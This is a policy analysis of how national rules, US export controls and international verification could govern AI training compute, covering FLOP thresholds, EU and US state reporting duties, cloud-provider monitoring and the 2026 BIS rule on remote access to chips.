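# Combining national rules, export controls and international verification to govern AI training compute

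## What are the three layers, and why is one not enough?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. Much of AI's progress since about 2010 has come from increases in training compute, and governments have started to use it to govern AI. Compute governance has three layers. National rules apply to the companies under a state's own jurisdiction. Export controls let a state that supplies AI chips restrict their shipment to other countries. International verification lets outsiders check what states and their companies declare, if those states agree to it.

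### Counting the computation

A training run takes place on a cluster, a set of AI chips wired together to work as a single system. The chips are data-centre processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Analysts usually measure any mix of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, on sale since 2022, that would give the same performance.

Multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that goes into useful work gives the training compute. Take 20,000 chips that each manage 10^15 operations a second, roughly an H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. Run them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and suppose that 40% of the peak is useful and the rest goes on waiting for data and for other chips:

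20,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

A regulator can also do this calculation in reverse, using a cluster's specifications to tell whether it could complete a run of a given size (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). So a compute threshold, the line above which a rule applies, can refer either to a run's total operations or to a cluster's speed. People easily confuse the two. For example, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) gives the European Union's threshold of 10^25 as operations per second, when it is a total for the whole run. The run above would exceed that total seven times over.

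A compute threshold is a proxy for what a model can do. It relies on scaling laws, the finding that a model's basic performance improves smoothly as developers add compute, data and model size. A fixed threshold becomes a worse proxy over time for two reasons. First, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the research institute Epoch AI, and the largest run it knows of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold therefore catches more models every year. Second, better algorithms get the same ability out of less compute, so some models that deserve attention fall below the threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes how a developer could stay below it deliberately, by training a large "teacher" model, never releasing it, and using it to train a smaller one. Sastry and colleagues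 add that narrow models, in military use for instance, may be dangerous at small scale. A threshold is best understood as a way to identify developers who need a closer look.

### Why compute and not data, algorithms or models

Most product regulation starts when a product reaches the market. Sastry and colleagues doubt that this is enough for AI, because a copy of a finished model needs few chips to run and may be held anywhere, including by thieves. Training is the stage where the activity is large and few actors are involved. Compute is the easiest training input to govern because, as Sastry and colleagues argue, it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

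Twenty thousand H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a building that uses that much power is hard to hide. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, calculated that four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the chips inside amounted to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is precise enough to rank sites, since Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much compute. But the estimate doesn't show what the chips are computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and training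 on one side and serving customers on the other, so a huge data centre is weak evidence of a huge training run.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Data and algorithms lack this property once published, because copying them is free. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, also lack excludability after a leak or public release.

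Anyone with access can count AI chips, and the chips' speeds are known. The stock of AI chips sold worldwide had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Individual training runs are harder to measure from outside. Epoch AI had to infer the training compute of some language models from their benchmark scores because the developers disclosed too little.

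The supply chain adds leverage because a few companies dominate it. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips and nearly all the capacity for packaging them with their memory. Epoch AI names three main producers of that memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. China is building an alternative, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Ownership is also concentrated, with five American companies holding around 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

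Frontier training may not stay at single, countable sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines scattered across continents. He also cites the sceptic Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would take control of computing in general. That goes too far for now, because a frontier run still needs tens of thousands of chips and nobody has shown that scattered training can keep up. But Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which making them longer would no longer be worthwhile. Spreading the work across more clusters is one way to keep growing, so ordinary commercial practice, and not only evasion, may make the single site less typical.

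### Who acts, on whom, and by what right

National rules are the laws that a government applies to companies in its jurisdiction that develop AI, operate data centres or rent out cloud computing power. A regulator can demand reports, impose fines and go to court, but it has, in Ansari's words, "limited reach beyond its borders".

Export controls rest on the law of the supplier state. That state requires sellers, and anyone who later resells or moves the goods, to get a licence, which it refuses when it objects to the buyer or the use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles this. The buyer's government does not have to agree. The controls are effective because the supply chain is concentrated, so a refused buyer has few other suppliers.

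International verification means that an outside party, such as an international agency or a team from another state, checks whether a declaration is true or a commitment has been kept. It examines states and, through them, companies, and its authority comes from the states' agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model, works with the consent of the states it inspects and has no power to shut down a reactor.

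Ansari's own three layers are domestic regulation, bilateral enforcement and multilateral treaty verification. His examples of bilateral enforcement include two different arrangements, one between the United States and an ally and one between the United States and China. Working with an ally extends export controls. The ally might check shipments and visit data centres to keep chips from a third country, which has no say in the arrangement. An agreement between rivals is verification with only two members. Each limits and inspects the other, and neither will accept a check that it cannot impose in return.

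Ansari rates remote disablement, the power to switch off chips after delivery, as a strong fit for bilateral enforcement. A partner state might accept this as a condition of receiving chips, but a rival almost certainly would not unless both sides shared control over it. Ansari also says the idea's political prospects depend on sharing that authority.

### One cluster, four countries

Suppose that an American firm designs the 20,000 chips in the calculation above. A Taiwanese factory makes them, a Malaysian company installs them in a data centre in Malaysia, and a developer headquartered in a fourth country rents the whole cluster for 100 days. Renting like this is normal. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use.

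Each of the four governments has jurisdiction over part of this case. Washington can regulate the chip designer, but the designer doesn't train models. Taiwan can find out how many chips the factory made and for whom. Malaysia is best placed to observe the machine. It could impose a know-your-customer rule, which would require the operator to establish who the tenant is and who owns it, and it could ask for the billing records, which would show 20,000 chips in use for 100 days. Those records would not show what the model can do or whether anyone tested it. The developer knows that, and only its home government can easily compel it to answer. But that government has no right to enter the Malaysian building to check the answer, and if it has no rule on training, the developer may never be asked. A state with a large market can also influence foreign developers by attaching conditions to sales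 there, as the EU does, but this works only on developers who want to sell there.

The developer could also divide the run among eight providers in eight countries. Each would host just under 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below a threshold of 10^25. Ansari compares this to splitting bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit. The developer might still have to report the total to its home regulator, but if it filed a false report, no single provider's records would contradict it. This depends on training methods that tolerate slow connections and on providers not comparing records.

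American export law applies to the chips even though they never pass through the United States, because the foreign direct product rule covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Since 19 November 2026, a shipment like this one to Malaysia has needed a licence unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS can therefore learn before delivery who is buying the chips, how many and for what purpose, and it can refuse the licence.

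Renting used to be the weak point, since a tenant who logs in from abroad never takes possession of a chip. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a seller needs a licence when the buyer is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country such as China, even if the buyer is located elsewhere. The November rule covers tenants, and BIS (2026) describes its target as circumvention through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". If the fourth country is China, an exporter who knows that this cluster will serve the developer needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers a later change of use, so the operator cannot avoid it by installing the chips for a local customer and then switching tenants.

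Export controls do much less if the fourth country is a friendly one. Once BIS has allowed the sale, the developer may train a model of any size, with any amount of safety testing or none, unless BIS attached conditions. Even against a Chinese tenant, the control weakens after the sale. According to Ansari, export controls depend on someone being able to check the end use after delivery, notice diversion (the movement of goods to a forbidden user or use) through other countries, and detect access through the cloud. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. The Malaysian operator loses rent if it asks too many questions, and the tenant can sign the contract through a subsidiary. By then the 20,000 chips are already installed, so BIS can only punish the violations it discovers and block the next order.

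Inspectors could visit the data centre if Malaysia let them in, but they would also need a statement to test. Suppose the fourth country has promised to declare every run above 10^25 FLOP and has declared none in Malaysia. A chip count, power records and the operator's logs could then expose a breach. Without the promise, the same evidence would show only that the data centre was busy. Both the host country and the developer's home country have to consent. Inspectors have no right to enter Malaysia unless it has signed, and if the developer's home country hasn't signed, the developer can rent computing power elsewhere, a workaround that the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* mentions. Such consent is hard to get even from allies. Bernabei and colleagues quote France's AI Commission, which complained that the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, would "contribute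 to reinforcing American dominance".

Verification also depends on information from the other two layers. A government can declare only what it knows, so it first needs a national rule that makes companies report. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that such self-reporting cannot replace outside checks, and Ansari found that the EU, US and UK measures he reviewed all relied on self-reporting. Inspectors who count 20,000 chips at a declared site cannot tell whether another 20,000 sit in an undeclared one unless they know how many the factory made and where each shipment went. Production records and export licences are the obvious sources for this information, and several designs would pool them in a chip registry, a record of who holds each advanced chip and where it is.

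The UN board outlines one way to connect the layers. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the compute provider would confirm the notice before granting access. In the example, this would require a reporting law in the fourth country, a duty on data centres in Malaysia to check for the notice, and a way for the Malaysian operator to confirm a notice filed abroad.

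## What do national rules require of large training runs?

Most laws on frontier AI require companies to provide safety documents, such as a plan for managing severe risks or a report of a serious incident. Few require companies to report how much compute they used, on which chips and where, which is what a government would have to declare to an international body. The European Union requires the most of these details, though the United States required more under its revoked executive order.

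### Notice to the European Commission

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets the deadline at two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The 20,000-chip cluster from the previous section would pass 10^25 FLOP on its fifteenth day of training. But a developer that books 20,000 chips for 100 days will have planned the training run in advance, so the two weeks should start before training begins.

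*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, tries to identify when a developer knows how much compute a training run will use. Developers start planning the infrastructure 3 to 12 months ahead, when any compute figure is still very uncertain. Small trial runs a few weeks before training give better estimates. The study favours the moment when the developer commits the chips, usually days or weeks before the start. A notice at that point could give the number and type of chips, the share of peak speed the developer expects, and the shortest and longest planned duration. An international inspector could reuse the notice almost unchanged, because it describes a particular cluster, which someone can check while the run is still going. This works less well when a developer keeps updating one model and the training has no clear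 start.

The Commission can test the declared figure by asking for a second calculation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Two of the six produce the model's prediction and four work out how to correct it. A model with 600 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore needs:

6 × 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

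That matches the figure from the cluster's chips and running time. Erben and colleagues would require both calculations from every developer and treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Energy use provides another check, because developers must record a model's training compute, training time and energy consumption, and give the Commission these records on request. At 25 megawatts, the example cluster would use 60 gigawatt-hours in 100 days, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the run was small. However, all these numbers come from the developer, who can falsify them consistently.

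Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published in July, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change that date.

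The European Commission's powers mostly concern what a model can do. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may request access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level the developer's own employees have. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It may appoint outside experts after checking their ownership ties and their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. An international body that needed independent inspectors could use the same check.

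The Omnibus also provides for on-site inspections, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes these as part of supervising AI systems, the products built on models. Neither power seems to include a right to count the chips in a training cluster. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the Act lets the Commission demand data from cloud providers, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

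Other governments see little of what the Commission collects. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, so outsiders can learn which models are listed but not how many chips trained them. The compute threshold may also change. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

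### Laws that ask for safety documents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have passed a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same compute and revenue thresholds but allows only 72 hours for an incident report. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, and the state has opened a register for the developers the act covers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the trade publication The Paypers.

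Neither law requires a developer to state its training compute. A company's listing on New York's register implies that it has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP, but doesn't show whether the total was 1.1 × 10^26 or five times that, or which data centre the company used. An international body could use the register to identify which companies to ask about their training runs, but it would have little other use for it.

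Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits concern safety, but a later law could also require auditors to compare a developer's compute records with its cloud bills. This may be the states' most useful contribution to verification, since the auditors are independent and would already have access to the company.

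China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate companies that offer such services to the Chinese public, rather than training runs. If a service could sway public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can issue warnings and suspend services. The measures have no compute threshold, and they exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. Under these measures, a Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model of any size without filing anything, as long as it kept the model in-house. China would need to create a new reporting duty for training runs if it were part of an agreement.

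At the federal level, the United States has promises and proposed laws. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and carries no penalty. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. None of these deadlines is for declaring a training run.

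Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none was law as of 4 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before releasing an advanced model, which is too late to check a training run in progress. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a training run as it happened. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

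The choice of department matters too, because BIS is also part of Commerce. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) had suggested placing AI oversight in Commerce partly so that it could work with BIS. One department would then know both who bought the chips and who was training on them.

### The American order that asked about compute

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, set out three duties that would have shown the government where large-scale training was happening. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, along with their security measures. Owners of very large clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. Cloud providers were to identify foreign customers and report any that trained a model above the threshold.

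The cluster rule applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, if the network connecting the chips was also fast enough. A cluster of 20,000 H100s has a fifth of that speed, so its owner did not have to report it, even though it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days. Heim and colleagues recognised that the rule would miss some clusters capable of frontier training, but still valued it as a way to identify the main companies. An international body would probably want a lower threshold, because its inspectors need to know about any site that could exceed a declared limit.

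Ansari argues that the order showed reporting by cloud providers to be operationally feasible. That is generous, because the detailed rules for providers were still only a proposal when the order ended. The proposed rules also left out American customers, so the government would have learned about those customers' runs only from the developers themselves. The order relied on emergency and defence-production powers instead of a new statute, so a new president was able to end it.

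### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider is useful to a regulator because it has its own records of what a developer did. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and studied the privacy policies of others to find out what they collect. Every provider knows which chips a customer ordered and for how many hours, because it bills for them. Customers can hardly falsify those records. Providers also monitor the power a cluster draws and the traffic between its machines, to keep the equipment working. Some record how busy each chip's processing cores and memory are. Providers don't normally look at the customer's code or data, and their contracts generally forbid it.

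From billing data alone, a provider can calculate only the maximum compute a customer could have used, which assumes that the rented chips ran at peak speed throughout. For 20,000 chips over 100 days, that is 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the provider also knows how busy the chips were, it can estimate the compute actually used, which in this example is 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, relying on the maximum would wrongly place this customer above the line. The provider cannot tell from either figure whether the customer trained one large model or ten small ones, or served an existing model to the public.

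The provider has to classify a workload to find out whether it is a training run. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks. The chips exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. A cluster that serves users, by contrast, constantly receives requests and sends back answers. The provider can write rules based on these differences or train a classifier on past examples.

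Classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs at an MIT computing centre reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Researchers mostly produced the labelled examples themselves, on a few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide anything. If a provider ran 1,000 large jobs, 10 of them reportable training runs, a classifier that was wrong about one job in twenty would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 50 jobs that are not reportable. Heim and colleagues warn that such an error rate may be too high if each flag means a report to the government. The more recent *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

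A classifier is therefore more useful for choosing which customers to question than for proving a violation. Heim and colleagues propose that customers declare what a job is for, that the software compare the job with the declaration, and that a person review doubtful cases. An international inspector could use the same declarations if providers kept the underlying records long enough.

### How a know-your-customer rule would work

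A know-your-customer rule for compute would be modelled on the rules that require banks to check who their clients are. The duty would start when a customer asks for a cluster that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Few customers ever do, so the provider can look closely at each one. It would collect the company's registration, payment details and the names of the people in charge, then trace the beneficial owner, the person or organisation that ultimately controls the customer. Tracing the owner is the difficult part, because names, addresses and internet locations are much easier to fake than a bill for 20,000 chips. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the banks' methods for high-risk clients, which can include paying for an intelligence report on the owners.

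The provider would next check the customer against government lists of restricted companies and ask what the cluster is for. If the law requires advance notice of a large run, the provider could also check for that notice.

Once the job is running, the provider counts chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which the provider sets warnings at fixed fractions of the regulatory threshold, without ever looking at the customer's data. At 40% of peak speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. The example cluster would reach a warning set at half that after a week. The provider could then compare the job with the customer's declaration, ask questions, and report the case if the answers didn't fit. It can also cut the customer off, but the American order gave it no explicit authority to stop a foreign customer's training run over possible later misuse of the model.

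### What the records miss

A provider's records are most useful for checking a developer's declaration when the provider is independent of the developer. Google trains on its own chips in its own data centres, so a rule that applied only to sales of cloud computing would miss it. Heim and colleagues would therefore extend the rule to compute that a company supplies to itself. This would bring Google's cluster under the law, but the same company would write both the declaration and the records used to check it. Financial ties also weaken the check. Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, which is also one of its investors, and both gain if Anthropic's models improve quickly.

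For these cases, Heim and colleagues propose spot checks, whistleblower protection, licences for large providers and a chip registry. Erben and colleagues would add a map of known clusters and their owners, based on company announcements, compulsory reports and chip sellers' records, and use satellite images to find undeclared sites. A map would help international inspectors more than most of the safety documents the state laws require, because it would show them where to go.

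Splitting a run among several providers is harder to deal with. A developer might train for a few days at each provider in turn. Heim and colleagues point out that total compute at each provider would then stay low while computing speed would be high, so providers should report unusually fast clusters as well as large totals. Reporting speed helps less when the developer uses all the providers at once, as in the eight-country example, where each provider would see a fairly ordinary customer with 2,500 chips.

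Heim and colleagues doubt that developers of the largest models could stay below a threshold by splitting a run among providers. If the threshold is just above today's biggest run, and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, the developer would have to find more than ten suitable providers. This argument holds for runs far above the threshold, such as a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would need more than 50 providers under the EU's threshold. But a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would need only three. The incentive to hide is also strong for such a run, because a small reduction in the declared figure removes all the duties that come with the presumption.

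The direct remedy is for providers to pool their records so that someone can add up each customer's total. Heim and colleagues think providers could do this without revealing much about their clients, but it raises antitrust concerns and privacy problems, especially across borders. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest an American provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the US government in return. In the example, the developer's home government would receive the Malaysian operator's records and could compare them with the developer's report. The home government would need a similar arrangement with every country where the developer might rent chips.

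## How do export controls reach compute abroad, and how well are they enforced?

The United States can impose duties on a Malaysian data centre without a data-sharing agreement with Malaysia, by attaching the duties to the chips. Since November 2026, those duties have also depended on who will rent the finished cluster. The duties are binding and fairly precise, but the evidence on how well they are enforced is weak, because nobody can count the chips that reach forbidden users.

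### From the first controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2022, BIS stopped Nvidia, AMD and other American designers from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), from the think tank CSIS, called this a landmark in US-China relations. The original rule restricted a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats the data-exchange test as a mistake, since companies could still sell China fast chips with slower connections.

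BIS dropped that test a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and began measuring chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The main threshold for a licence was 4,800.

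The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, extended the controls to the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other arms-embargoed countries were still barred from buying them. Each of the 120 or more countries in the middle tier, including Malaysia, got a quota of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would have used two-fifths of Malaysia's quota.

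A data-centre company could build beyond the quota if BIS approved it in advance as a "validated end user". A company from the United States or a close ally could get one approval covering most of the world, but it had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI compute in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. Approved companies also had to meet conditions on cybersecurity, building security, staff vetting and regular reporting. BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for three of the security conditions.

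This was conditional supply, in which a state sells a scarce input only to buyers or states that accept oversight. It would have shown BIS where the large operators kept their chips and given those operators a commercial reason to accept inspection. But it also limited how much computing power friendly governments could have. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this might push them towards a rival supply chain led by China, and cited Malaysia, which was on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026.

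On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the duties began, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The quotas and security conditions were therefore never tested in practice, and they are evidence only of what the American government was once willing to demand.

The announcement also cast doubt on an older rule. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations, and exporters began to ask whether it still applied, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips exporters shipped in the meantime. Data centres that already had the chips could keep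 using them.

The rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed the quotas, the approval scheme for data centres and a control on exporting model weights. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) lists these changes section by section. The control on weights had applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Without that threshold, the chip controls are based only on hardware, so a licence application need not state how large a training run the buyer plans.

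### When a foreign data centre needs a licence

From 2009, BIS held that renting out computing power is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* was calling cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies.

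BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), keeps much of the old position on cloud services but controls the chips according to who will use them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to a company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country. More than 20 countries are in the embargoed group, including Iran and North Korea, but the rule matters mostly for China.

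A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP in total, or about 750 H100s. The example cluster has 320 million TPP, about 27 times the threshold. Because TPP measures speed, an exporter can apply the test before any training starts, but relating the figure to a training run takes a further calculation. The threshold is low enough to cover the eight-country split from the first section. Each provider would host 2,500 chips, or 40 million TPP, and would need a licence to serve a Chinese developer, even though its share of the run would stay below the EU's 10^25 FLOP.

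BIS also counts "linked data centers" together toward the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. A cloud company that runs several buildings around Johor this way can't count each one separately. The rule is less clear when unrelated companies own the buildings and only the tenant connects them. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues for industry comment.

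A company's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, is headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary with an ultimate parent headquartered in China counts as Chinese. Exporters and data centres must also check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the embargoed countries. A minority Chinese stake is therefore a reason to ask more questions, but it doesn't by itself mean a licence is required.

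In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. An exporter that never asks who will rent the cluster therefore can't rely on its ignorance. In practice, this makes know-your-customer checks a condition for buying chips abroad, although the US government never completed its rule requiring them of its own cloud providers. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, reports that Nvidia has told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

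If a later change of tenant triggers the rule, the operator must get the licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. The rule also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers, because the usual exemption for goods with a small share of American content doesn't apply.

BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so approval is possible. BIS also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what a shopper or social-media user sees next. This exemption is harder to enforce than the rest of the rule because an operator's bills don't show whether a tenant is ranking videos or training a language model. The workload classifiers from the previous section could help, unless the tenant disguises the job.

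Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", which means BIS could block their next order of chips. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", so a court may have to decide how far the rule applies to existing contracts.

Although its title calls it "interim", the rule has been legally binding since 19 November 2026. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and may then amend it. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction.

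The rule still depends on an export, or on a transfer in a foreign country, so it does not clearly cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. The Remote Access Security Act would cover such rentals by letting BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The House passed it on 12 January 2026. The Senate has its own version, and Morales still described a bill as pending there in November.

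### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the November rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. The rule also restores the older licence requirements for several other groups of countries.

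The exemption for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent applies only if the exporter reports the shipments. According to Gayed, the reports are monthly and the first cycle began on 1 December 2026. The exemption doesn't cover the rule on tenants. An American cloud company can equip a data hall in Johor without a licence, but it needs one if it knows the hall will provide a Chinese developer with more than 750 H100s' worth of compute.

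BIS could use the reports and licence applications to start a chip registry, at least for new shipments to these five countries, though it would leave out chips that arrived earlier. The records also belong to the US government. Malaysia has no automatic right to see them, and an international inspector would have to ask the United States for them.

BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with measures such as import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. It may also put foreign companies on the Entity List, a blacklist of buyers that need a licence for American goods. Host governments are not obliged to help, but those that want to keep their data-centre industry have a strong reason to do so. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the crackdown could "snuff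 out" the region's data-centre boom.

The rule also tightens controls on chip manufacturing. Manufacturers must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless the designer can show otherwise, and designers from countries that need a licence now have fewer ways to show this. This keeps a company from having a restricted chip made to its own design instead of buying one from Nvidia.

### What partner governments do

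American investigators cannot search offices or make arrests abroad, so enforcement there depends on other states' laws. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but its prosecutors can act if someone lies to a supplier. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server companies about where the equipment would end up. The government valued the transactions at $390 million.

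After the November rule, Singapore said it does not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to violate other countries' laws, but this statement creates no new offence (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that Singapore is talking to American officials about the licence requirements.

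Malaysia has gone further in law. Since July 2025, it has required a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin, and companies must notify the government at least 30 days in advance. A chip that leaves Malaysia lawfully may therefore need approval from both the Malaysian and American governments. The permit helps against smuggling, but it doesn't apply to a Chinese tenant who uses chips that stay in Malaysia. To cover that use, Malaysia would need its own know-your-customer rule, or its operators would have to comply with the American one.

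The Gulf states have bargained for access instead. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones. Saudi Arabia made its own agreements on AI the same month. These announcements were political commitments, and binding authorisations followed in November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each authorisation covers far more compute than the example cluster.

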